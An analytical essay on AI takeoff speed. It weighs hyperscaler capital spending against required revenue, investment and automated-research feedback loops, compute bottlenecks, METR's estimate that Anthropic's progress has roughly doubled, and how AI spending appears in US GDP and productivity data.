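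The equal yearly payment that repays a sum C over n years at a return of r is C × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n). This comes to $109 billion a year for the servers and $30 billion for the buildings, or $139 billion in total. The companies have to make these payments from the revenue left after electricity, staff and other running costs. If 60% of revenue is left, they need $139 billion ÷ 0.6, or about $232 billion, in revenue a year.

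| Life of the servers | 60% of revenue left | 40% of revenue left |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $232 billion | $347 billion |
| 4 years | $300 billion | $449 billion |
| 3 years | $368 billion | $552 billion |

Amazon's results imply an operating margin of 39% for its cloud business, and those reported in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) imply 36% for Google's. These margins already subtract depreciation, but this calculation needs the share of revenue left before depreciation, which is higher. So 60% is a reasonable guess for an established cloud business, though the share would be closer to 40% if competition forced prices down.

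The life of the servers is much less certain. A chip can work after six years but earn very little if newer ones do the same job far more cheaply. In July, Microsoft lengthened the assumed life of its data centres, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026). This lowers yearly depreciation and raises reported profit, but it doesn't change how long the assets earn money.

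For comparison, the annualised revenue of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses rose by about $157 billion between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, to $440 billion. The increase is about two thirds of $232 billion. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the companies, because much of the equipment they bought in 2026 has hardly begun to earn anything, and because Alphabet and Meta also use AI to sell advertising. But it also favours them, because it attributes all the growth in cloud revenue to AI.

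Amazon provides a cleaner test because its chief executive, Andy Jassy, has forecast its cloud revenue growth. He expects cloud revenue, now running at $184 billion a year, to grow by more than 40% in 2027, which would add about $74 billion. On the six-year, 60% assumptions, Amazon's $220 billion of capex in 2026 requires about $70 billion of additional yearly revenue, or $90 billion if servers last only four years. So the spending would narrowly pay for itself if Jassy's forecast is right and servers last six years.

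Each year's capex also adds to the revenue required. On the most favourable assumptions in the table, a further $1 trillion in 2027 would require another $317 billion a year, bringing the total for both years' capex to about $550 billion a year. That is a large sum, but earning it would not require AI to replace most workers. The 2026 capex is therefore consistent with a gradual takeoff, and with AI remaining an ordinary, if very successful, industry.

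### How much believers in full automation would spend

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a mathematical model of the world economy, gives an idea of how much larger the spending might be if investors were certain that AI would soon do all work. In the model, investment buys chips and research, which increase effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). As effective compute grows, AI can do more tasks, which raises output, and some of that output pays for more investment. Whether higher investment speeds up AI progress in this way is a separate empirical question.

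*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) models a planner with perfect foresight who chooses how much the world invests to maximise the value of people's consumption over time, knowing that enough effective compute can automate any task. In the model, the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. The figure is so high because the world pays workers about $50 trillion a year, so automating their work even slightly sooner is worth an enormous amount.

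The four hyperscalers' $730 billion is about 3% of that, and well under 1% of world output. The gap could mean that investors think full automation is unlikely or distant, but there are other reasons they might spend so much less.

Potlogea and Ho tested some of them by adding obstacles to the model. Having the planner ignore most of the benefits that AI research brings to other firms hardly changed first-year investment. Adding a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks reduced it to about 15% of world output. That is still more than twenty times what the hyperscalers spend, so moderate doubt about how much AI can automate cannot close the gap by itself in this model.

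Competition might do more to explain it. The planner counts every benefit to society, while a data-centre owner counts only its own profit. Suppose an extra $1 trillion of investment, if it succeeded, would bring full automation forward by a year, and that this would be worth $50 trillion. If investors kept all of that value, they would break even at a 2% chance of success. If competition left them a tenth of it, they would need a 20% chance. The *GATE* paper leaves out market structure, and its adjustment for research benefits doesn't cover competition between data-centre owners.

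Financial limits rule out investment anywhere near $25 trillion, whatever investors believe. That is more than four fifths of everything the world invests. The planner can redirect the whole world's savings, but real companies have to persuade lenders and shareholders, who have started to object at less than a thirtieth of $25 trillion.

Physical limits would constrain expansion even if the money were available. Chip factories and the plants that package processors with memory take years to build, and data centres also need grid connections. GATE makes rapid expansion more expensive, but evidently not by enough, since its default run immediately puts about 20% of world output into AI, a result Epoch AI itself calls unrealistic. Supply already seems tight at today's spending, judging by Microsoft's late deliveries and higher memory prices. Jassy said Amazon's customers were taking new AI chips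 almost as fast as the company could install them.

Financial and physical limits would keep spending far below $25 trillion even if every investor expected full automation by 2030, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of what investors believe. Doubt probably still explains some of the gap. A company certain of near-term automation would borrow to its limit and pay suppliers in advance to build more factories, but Microsoft still had positive free cash flow. Low capex would also be poor evidence against a software feedback loop, which can run on existing chips. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that GATE cannot represent that scenario as people usually describe it.

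Another problem with using GATE as a benchmark is that, by default, it predicts that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They still conclude that the world may be investing too little in AI, but they are unsure why the model's investment figure is so far above actual spending. GATE is more useful for showing how large the payoff from AI could be than for estimating what a sensible investor would spend today.

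### A rational bet or a bubble

Wachter and Wachter work in the opposite direction, inferring what companies must expect from what they spend. They assume that firms keep building data centres until one more would add nothing to profit. On that assumption, current spending plans imply that productivity in the AI sector will rise by about 170%. In their moderate scenario, the sector grows from roughly 3% to 8% of the economy and leaves GDP about 5% higher in 2030 than it would otherwise be. Their most extreme scenario puts GDP 58% higher, but it adds two more productivity booms, in 2029 and 2030, each with a 50% chance. Most of the 58% comes from these added booms, so the spending data cannot support that figure.

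Even the moderate result depends on firms being right about AI and acting only on expected profit. If they are racing one another, each may build more than it would alone, because losing the market would be worse than wasting some money. Jassy calls AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity, which could justify either sound or excessive investment. Shortages would bias the estimate downward, since firms that cannot get all the chips they want must expect higher returns than their spending implies.

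People who see a bubble can point to negative free cash flow, guarantees for other companies' debts and customers whose ability to pay depends on continued growth. But the cloud companies' new capacity is filling up, unlike much of the cable laid in the telecoms boom. Google's cloud revenue doubled in the past year and Microsoft was short of capacity. This makes a bust in the next few quarters less likely, but it is weaker evidence against one in 2028 or later, when the data centres that companies are ordering now will need customers.

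The two readings are also compatible, because investors can make a sensible bet and still lose money. What happens to the chips matters more for judging takeoff speed. If a company fails but its data centres keep running under new owners, AI developers could have cheaper computing power for several years, even as orders for new chips collapse.

Chip rental prices would be an early clue to which reading is right. Prices that stay high as new data centres open would support the companies' forecasts. Falling prices combined with idle chips and cancelled orders would support the bubble reading, but falling prices alone would not, because better chips normally make older ones cheaper to rent.

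## Working out whether investment speeds up AI progress

If higher spending makes AI improve faster, revenue and capex help predict capability. But if progress now depends mainly on AI doing research, AI could start improving faster even if spending grew no faster than before.

The argument that investment speeds up AI progress rests on a feedback loop. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more compute, which makes better AI. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls this a flywheel. The loop clearly exists in some form, because developers spend their revenue on chips. It is much less clear whether it is strong enough to accelerate progress or only to sustain the usual pace.

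### The four links

**Capability to revenue.** The leading developer's revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, although diffusion accounts for some of that. Todd expects prices to understate the value of AI because open-source competitors push them down. An improvement that rivals soon copy could therefore benefit customers greatly but add little to the money available for chips.

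**Revenue to investment.** Developers' spending depends on funding from investors as well as revenue from customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had expenses of about $9.7 billion and revenue of about $4.5 billion in 2025. Training models cost $4.1 billion, equal to about nine tenths of that revenue.

Chip production and construction limit how fast investment can increase the world's supply of compute, but a single developer can increase its own compute faster for a while by taking compute from other users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used under half.

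Suppose these five used 40% of the world's compute, and their compute tripled each year while the world's doubled. Their share would be 60% after one year and 90% after two. It would reach 100% during the third year, and from then on their compute could grow only as fast as the world's.

**Compute to capability.** Developers use compute to train models and to run experiments that test new methods, so more compute allows larger training runs now and better algorithms later. The most disputed part of the loop is how much the extra compute helps and how far clever researchers can manage without it.

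### A simple model of the loop

The model below is only an illustration. Let K be developers' compute, measured so that K = 1 today, and let their revenue be proportional to K^e. The exponent e shows how strongly revenue responds to compute, so 1% more compute brings in about e% more revenue. Developers spend a fixed share of their revenue on new compute, its price stays the same and old chips never wear out. Compute then grows according to

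dK/dt = r × K^e,

where r is the reinvestment rate, meaning the compute that a year of spending at today's level would add, as a multiple of the compute that already exists. Dividing both sides by K gives a growth rate of r × K^(e−1). If e is below 1, this rate falls as K rises, so growth slows relative to an exponential. At e = 1 the rate is constant and growth is exponential. Above 1, the rate keeps rising.

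The table shows how much compute there would be at a reinvestment rate of 1 a year.

| Years from now | e = 0.8 | e = 1 | e = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |

At e = 1.2, the formula gives infinite compute after five years, so the model must fail before then. The three columns are almost the same after one year, so a short run of data is very weak evidence about which one is right.

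Construction delays slow the loop considerably. If revenue earned today becomes working compute a year later, then at e = 1 and r = 1 the growth rate g must satisfy g × exp(g) = 1. This gives g = 0.567, so compute grows about 1.8-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold without the delay. Annual growth would be 2.3-fold with a three-month delay and 1.5-fold with a two-year delay. When e is above 1, growth still accelerates despite a delay, but compute no longer becomes infinite on a fixed date.

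OpenAI's history gives a rough estimate of e. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) found that OpenAI's compute for research and training had grown at nearly the same rate as the length of software tasks AI could complete. That length has doubled about every seven months, so it has grown about 3.3-fold a year. OpenAI's revenue grew 3.4-fold a year on Epoch AI's fitted trend, so e would be ln(3.4) ÷ ln(3.3), or about 1.

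This estimate is probably too high, because diffusion would have raised revenue even with the same compute. The two trends also cover different years, and the compute figure leaves out the chips used to serve customers. So OpenAI's record is consistent with a loop that sustains exponential growth, but it isn't good evidence that the loop makes growth accelerate.

The combined revenue of leading developers seemed to accelerate until mid-2026. But Todd points out that Anthropic, which was growing much faster than OpenAI, made up a growing share of the total. That shift makes the total accelerate even if neither company does. Growth in combined revenue has since fallen back to about 3-fold, which is also hard to reconcile with e well above 1.

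### Spending ahead of revenue

Outside finance lets developers buy compute before they have earned the money for it, which the model represents as a higher reinvestment rate, r. At e = 1, doubling r from 1 to 2 would raise growth from 2.7-fold to 7.4-fold a year if buildings and chips arrived immediately, but only from 1.8-fold to 2.3-fold if they took a year to arrive.

Finance also makes the loop less stable, because investors provide it when they expect growth. Suppose a developer needs one unit of compute for each $1 billion of yearly revenue, and its revenue grows from $100 billion to $200 billion, $300 billion and then $375 billion. It buys 100 units for the first increase, 100 for the second and 75 for the third. Revenue is still growing by 25%, but orders for new compute have fallen by a quarter. Lenders who had expected orders to double every year might then refuse to fund projects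 that would have paid for themselves.

Contracts would make the reversal worse. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases for the twelve months after September 2026 come to 87% of its October revenue run rate, and the yearly bill then rises by about two thirds. If its revenue stopped growing, Anthropic could not pay for the compute it has already ordered.

A developer in that position would probably cut research first, because serving customers brings in revenue. A richer rival might then rent the unused chips for its own research. But if investors lost confidence in the whole industry, capability progress could slow within months, well before the supply of chips stopped growing.

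### What slower compute growth would do

Whitfill and colleagues estimated how much a slowdown in compute would delay capabilities. They measured capability by time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, based on how long it would take a skilled human.

In their model, time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms improve when developers spend compute on experiments, although new ideas may get harder to find. After some months of adjustment, the growth of algorithmic efficiency settles at a fixed multiple of the growth of experimental compute. This gives

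growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + k × growth of experimental compute),

where all the growth rates are continuous ones. For OpenAI, the researchers put γ at about 0.45 and k at about 0.95. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate also halves the growth of time horizon.

Compute and time horizon have both risen steadily since 2019, and any two steady trends will look proportional whether or not one causes the other. Whitfill and colleagues therefore compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family use essentially the same algorithms, so they differ mainly in compute. If the theory is right, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for both families.

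A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each family and benchmark, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model had used its training compute. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and the data cover only two families. Still, this is better evidence that compute matters than the historical trends alone.

The researchers then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. On those projections, AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more, because more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth slows.

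They also tested a version in which human researchers count as an input to better algorithms. In that version, halving the growth of compute while leaving hiring unchanged reduces the growth of time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Both versions assume that AI does none of the research, which rules out a software feedback loop. The study therefore shows how much a capex slowdown would slow AI progress if people still had to find the new ideas.

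### Investment compared with other feedback loops

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) combined investment and automated research in one simulation. In the simulation, capability depended on effective compute, which rose as companies spent more, chips improved and algorithms became more efficient. AI gradually took over the research on chips and algorithms, so progress sped up. Davidson's median estimate for the length of takeoff, from 20% to full automation of cognitive tasks, was about three years.

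That estimate is now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and others have since tried to work out which parts of the simulation could produce acceleration by themselves. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson now works, describes three loops, each of which requires AI to replace the people who currently do the work. In the software loop, AI does all the research at AI developers. In the chip-technology loop, it also does the research at companies such as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC, so each factory produces better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories.

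The investment loop does not need any of this automation and is already running. The table compares all four loops. The probabilities come from Forethought and do not account for human obstacles such as regulation. The economic traces follow from how each loop works.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Economic trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Months for servers, years for buildings | Depends on e | Revenue, borrowing and capex rise together |
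| Software | About three months to train a model | About 50% | Very little at first, though research may take chips from customers |
| Chip technology | Many months to change factories and produce chips | About 65% | Compute gets cheaper unusually fast, so it grows faster than capex |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 80% | Capex spreads to factories, power, mines and robots, and GDP growth rises |

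Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) explains where the probabilities come from. For each loop, it estimates r, the number of times output doubles when total research effort doubles (unrelated to the reinvestment rate above). Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each doubling then takes less time than the last. The central estimate is 1.2 for software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and about 4 for chip technology. For robots that build robots, r should be at least 1, since twice as many robots can build twice as much, unless raw materials become scarce.

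The software loop is the fastest but also the least likely to accelerate by itself. If it is too weak alone, the slower loops could still add to its effect. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% when chip production is included. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, progress starts at roughly the 2020–2024 pace and becomes extremely fast only after AI has taken over chip production. This takeoff would be gradual and very visible in economic data. In another scenario, software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst, then slows until better chips arrive. The burst could end before capex or GDP responded.

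### Whether compute holds back automated research

The strongest objection to a fast software loop is that experiments need chips. A million AI researchers might think of new ideas very quickly but spend most of their time waiting for chips to test them.

Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute. If it is below 1, compute limits how fast research can go, however many researchers there are. A software explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

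Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek divided their budgets between compute and staff from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs should increase its compute per employee by σ%, so the size of the increase can be used to estimate σ.

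One estimate of σ, based on 27 observations that each cover one company in one year, is 2.58. At that value, labour and compute are easy to substitute for each other, and a software explosion is at least possible.

They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. As models grow, each such experiment uses more compute, so its price rises even as the price of compute falls. In this version, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

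The data are too weak to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most of the companies, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This is a particular problem for the second version, which uses training compute to help explain a number calculated from training compute. They warn this estimate could be badly wrong. The first version has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the calculation should not have changed the answer.

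A few months earlier, Davidson had argued in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that estimates of σ from other industries overstate the importance of compute. If labour and compute have equal weight, the fastest possible software progress with a fixed stock of chips is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times today's speed.

| σ | Maximum speed of software progress |
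|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |

Epoch AI had cited an estimate of about 0.7 for American manufacturing. Davidson finds the resulting ceiling of 6 implausible because it would apply even to trillions of superintelligent researchers, who could design much better experiments, stop the unpromising ones early and learn more from small ones. A washing-machine factory offers far fewer such opportunities.

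Better algorithms also let experiments use less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. Over the past decade, the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of compute, so the world can run fewer experiments close to that size. Algorithms have kept improving anyway, which is evidence against the objection that only experiments near that size matter.

Davidson's best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1. In that range, a shortage of compute would hardly slow a software explosion early on but could stop it later. He gives a 10–40% chance that, despite this bottleneck, software alone will raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year. That would be a fast takeoff in capability that needed no additional investment.

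### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until late 2026, this dispute was about what would happen once AI could do a large share of AI research. METR's assessment of Anthropic gives some evidence of what has already happened. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

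The estimate that the pace of progress has roughly doubled since October 2025 comes from scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. These scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when progress first sped up, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

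The speed-up was larger than some well-informed people had expected. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold for the year. Adding the most recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, so outsiders tracking only public models would have seen less acceleration and might have dismissed it as a single jump.

The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer, which is one reason for caution. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its progress since, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Many of the benchmarks are also close to their maximum scores, and all of them test well-specified tasks. Readers cannot check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR relied on.

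A change of method can also speed up progress without AI doing more of the research. Epoch AI found that, on three of four measures, scores rose two to three times as fast among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as among other models. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. Developers had begun to use more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer at around the same time, so it is hard to separate the causes.

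*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, so the software loop, as Forethought defines it, had not fully closed.

### What the speed-up implies for investment

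METR's finding counts against the simplest version of the investment loop, in which more revenue pays for larger training runs, which speed up progress. Training compute kept growing, and progress would presumably have been slower without that growth. But compute was not growing any faster than before, so its growth cannot explain why progress sped up.

The timing also makes it unlikely that revenue started the acceleration. The faster trend began in October 2025, but Anthropic's revenue grew fastest in early 2026, so money earned then could only have helped sustain it. Investors' money could have started it, since Anthropic was already spending about twice its revenue in 2025.

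Some of that money may have gone into compute for experiments. METR's conclusion about training compute doesn't rule this out, and Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that experiment compute probably matters a great deal. When AI helps researchers produce more ideas, chips for testing those ideas become more valuable, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand research compute in proportion.

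Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If AI triples effective labour and the company triples its research compute, software progress also triples. On a log scale, labour accounts for 55% of that increase and compute for 45%. Multiplying the 80% that METR credits to AI by 55% reduces AI's share to 44%.

This calculation assumes that Anthropic acted on its incentives. Chips were scarce in 2026, and any that Anthropic gave to researchers were unavailable to paying customers. If it could expand research compute only a little, AI's share would be closer to METR's 80%.

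In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much AI must be helping if research compute did not grow unusually fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. If training compute and better software had each supplied half of the past growth in effective compute, software would have to improve three times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast while training compute stayed on trend. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

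Researchers also need experiments, so speeding up their work speeds up software progress by less. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up needs four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra roughly estimates that the required increase in labour today is tenfold. This is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report in their own work, although people often misjudge their own productivity.

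The answer depends heavily on what one counts. In July, a researcher at METR (2026) guessed that a 3.5-fold gain for researchers would double the overall pace of research and development. That agrees with Greenblatt's formula, since 3.5^0.55 is about 2. If Anthropic had expanded its research compute as Tadepalli supposes, only a two- to threefold gain would be needed to produce the software progress Cotra calculates.

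Experimental compute could hardly have caused the whole acceleration. Under the formula from Whitfill and colleagues, if training compute stays on its old trend, doubling the pace of progress requires roughly tripling the continuous growth rate of experimental compute. A developer whose experimental compute had been growing 3.3-fold a year, as OpenAI's did, would need it to grow about 36-fold (3.3³) a year. Even a well-funded developer would struggle to get that many chips. The calculation assumes that the ECI rises in step with the logarithm of time horizon, but the requirement is so large that a moderate error would not change the conclusion.

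METR's finding also bears on the dispute about bottlenecks. If AI labour alone had made software progress 2.5 times as fast, σ would have to be at least 0.57 on Davidson's formula, because any lower value would put the ceiling below 2.5. That would contradict Whitfill and Wu's second version, which puts σ at roughly zero. But we still wouldn't know whether the ceiling is 6 or 100, which matters far more for what happens next. If research compute also grew quickly, however, even a very low σ could still be right.

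Investment also matters because AI systems that do research need chips to run. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of AI workers equals the effective compute available to run them divided by the compute each one needs. Part of what METR attributes to AI is therefore work by systems that Anthropic could run in large numbers only because it had paid for the hardware. A developer with the same AI model but a tenth of the chips would have got less help from it.

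The evidence suggests that investment made the speed-up possible and that AI's help with research was probably its largest cause. Total capex is then a poor guide to the pace of progress, because the same spending can have very different effects depending on whether the chips are used to serve customers or to do research.

Figures on how developers divide their compute would be more useful, and some are starting to appear. Epoch AI estimates the total compute used by five leading developers, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company allocates its own. If progress keeps accelerating only while research compute grows unusually fast, Tadepalli's explanation gains support, and a funding crisis would slow AI progress. If progress keeps accelerating without that growth, a fall in capex might do little to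 stop the acceleration.

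## Reading productivity and GDP figures

Productivity and GDP figures cover the whole economy, not just the small group of companies described by revenue and capex, so any takeoff in output must eventually appear in them. By late 2026 the US figures clearly show the data-centre boom. If using AI has also raised productivity, the effect is still too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

### How AI spending enters GDP

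GDP adds up consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, then subtracts imports. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), traces where each kind of AI spending falls in this sum.

A new data centre counts as investment. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on one in Virginia, including $6 billion on servers from Mexico and Taiwan. US investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $6 billion, so US GDP rises by $4 billion. Statisticians subtract the imports only because the investment figure includes them and they weren't produced in the US. The other $6 billion counts towards the GDP of the countries that made the servers. Mexico's exports of AI-related equipment now rival its exports of car parts.

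Sales of AI services add to GDP directly when the buyer is a final user. A personal ChatGPT subscription is consumption, and a foreign firm's use of an American data centre is an export. Computing power that a developer rents to train a model counts as investment in research if the developer's accounts record it that way. A training run can therefore add to GDP immediately, even if the model never generates revenue.

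AI that other firms buy is an intermediate input, so buying it doesn't in itself raise GDP. If a law firm with annual sales of $1 million starts paying $50,000 a year for AI and its sales stay the same, its contribution to GDP falls by $50,000, the developer's rises by $50,000, and the total doesn't change. If the firm uses the AI to handle 10% more cases at the same fees, GDP rises by $100,000. If it handles the same cases with one fewer lawyer, output per hour rises immediately, but GDP rises only when that lawyer finds other work.

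Carpinelli and colleagues know of no data on how AI sales divide between final users and firms. They assumed in January 2026 that final users bought a large share, because few other firms had adopted AI. That assumption looks weaker now that so much of the growth in revenue has come from coding agents, which are sold mainly to firms.

The national accounts largely leave out free services. A free chatbot has no price, so using it adds nothing to measured consumption. The accounts also partly miss the gains when paid services become cheaper or better. If a subscription stays at $20 a month while the model behind it improves, measured real consumption rises only if statisticians adjust the price for quality, which is hard to do for a product that changes every few months.

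### The effect of building and the effect of using

Building data centres raises demand for builders, electricians and equipment, and adds to GDP while the work goes on. Using AI lets the economy produce more with the same people and machines. Only the second effect could lead to a takeoff in output, but so far the first is much easier to see.

The building effect depends on the change in spending, because growth compares one period with another. If the hyperscalers spent $730 billion in both 2026 and 2027, with prices unchanged, their spending would add nothing to growth in 2027. If they cut it to $500 billion in 2027, it would subtract from growth.

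Estimates of the effect vary mostly because some subtract imports and others don't. According to Carpinelli and colleagues, the economist Jason Furman attributed 92% of the increase in US demand in the first half of 2025 to information-processing equipment and software. The research firm Evercore ISI put the contribution to growth at 70% before subtracting imports and much lower afterwards. Carpinelli and colleagues' own estimate of the contribution in the first quarter of 2025 falls from more than a percentage point to about 0.3 points once they subtract imports. For the next two quarters they get 0.6 and 0.2 points. They estimate an average of around 20% of GDP growth over the nine months, although their rounded quarterly figures imply closer to 15%.

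A rough calculation gives a similar answer for the past year. The four hyperscalers' quarterly capex rose by about $96 billion between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, or $384 billion at an annual rate. That is 1.2% of US GDP, which is roughly $32 trillion. If 60% of the increase went on American data centres, and 60% of that paid for imported equipment, the net contribution would be about 0.3 percentage points, or a seventh of the roughly 2.1% GDP growth. This leaves out other builders, such as Oracle, and most software, so the true share could be twice as large. It also ignores higher chip prices, which would make the real contribution smaller.

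Data centres may also displace other construction. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026, while home building shrank by 3.3% as data centres displaced it.

Once a data centre opens, its services can add to GDP too. Carpinelli and colleagues expected sales of these services to become about as large as the investment, because a rack of chips that cost $4.5 million to install could earn $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year at list prices. This now looks optimistic. Large technology companies spent more than $275 billion in the first nine months of 2025, but the annualised revenue of the three biggest cloud businesses rose by only about $157 billion over the following year. Some of the companies built data centres for their own use, which accounts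 for part of the gap. Much of the cloud revenue came from other firms, so it added to GDP only if those firms produced more.

Labour productivity mixes the two effects. Total factor productivity (TFP) leaves out the gains from additional equipment, but a sudden rise in demand can still increase it, because firms usually get more out of their existing staff before they hire. Another check is to look at industries that use AI but don't build data centres or sell to those that do. A productivity gain in those industries would be much better evidence that AI itself was raising productivity.

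### The latest US figures

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts annualised growth at 4.3%, up from a first estimate of 3.4%. In *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, Brown (2026) attributes the revision to consumer spending and to stronger business investment, driven by software and the AI build-out.

Labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the same quarter, according to the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), which summarises the official release. Output rose 3.7% and hours worked rose only 0.1%.

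| Quarter | GDP growth, annualised | Labour productivity growth, annualised |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | 0.1% | −0.9% |
| Second, 2025 | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Third, 2025 | 4.3% | 5.2% |
| Fourth, 2025 | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| First, 2026 | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Second, 2026 | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Third, 2026 | 4.3% | 3.6% |

The GDP figures for the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 are early estimates, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics has probably revised some of the older productivity figures slightly. The GDP and productivity columns move together because hours worked change little from one quarter to the next, so a strong quarter for productivity usually reflects only strong GDP growth.

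Growth over a full year is much more modest. The last four GDP growth figures average about 2.1%, well below the 3.1% average since 1947 given in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). Productivity also rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter. That is close to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' average of 2.2% a year since 1947 and above its average of 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. It is well below the average of about 3% in the boom of 1995 to 2004, when businesses were putting computers and the internet to use and productivity grew roughly twice as fast as in the preceding two decades.

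The productivity figure will probably be revised up, because it predates the upward revision to GDP. It covers nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76% of GDP. If the whole 0.9-point revision fell on them, their output growth would rise by about 1.2 points (0.9 ÷ 0.76). Productivity growth would then be about 4.8% for the quarter and 2.4% over the year.

Even 4.8% would not mean much by itself. A year earlier, The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* reported a similar jump of 4.9% and mentioned businesses' heavy investment in AI. Two quarters later, productivity growth was 0.3%. Growth has been 3.6% or more in eight of the fifteen quarters since the start of 2023, so the latest quarter is not unusual. Part of the third quarter's strength also came from goods that firms had produced but not yet sold. Econbrowser identifies these as the big difference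 from the second quarter in the first estimate. Chinn's *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (2026) reports forecasting models that put GDP growth back at 2.9% in the fourth quarter.

Revisions can also change a quarter's figures well after they were first discussed. Early estimates showed GDP shrinking at a rate of 0.6% in the first quarter of 2025, but the current estimate is 0.1% growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics raised productivity growth for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%, a 0.7-point change that is as large as many forecasts of AI's total annual effect on productivity growth.

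The gains are not yet broad. Manufacturing productivity grew at a rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter of 2026, and it fell by 1.7% among makers of nondurable goods such as food and chemicals. Broad automation should eventually raise productivity in many industries at once.

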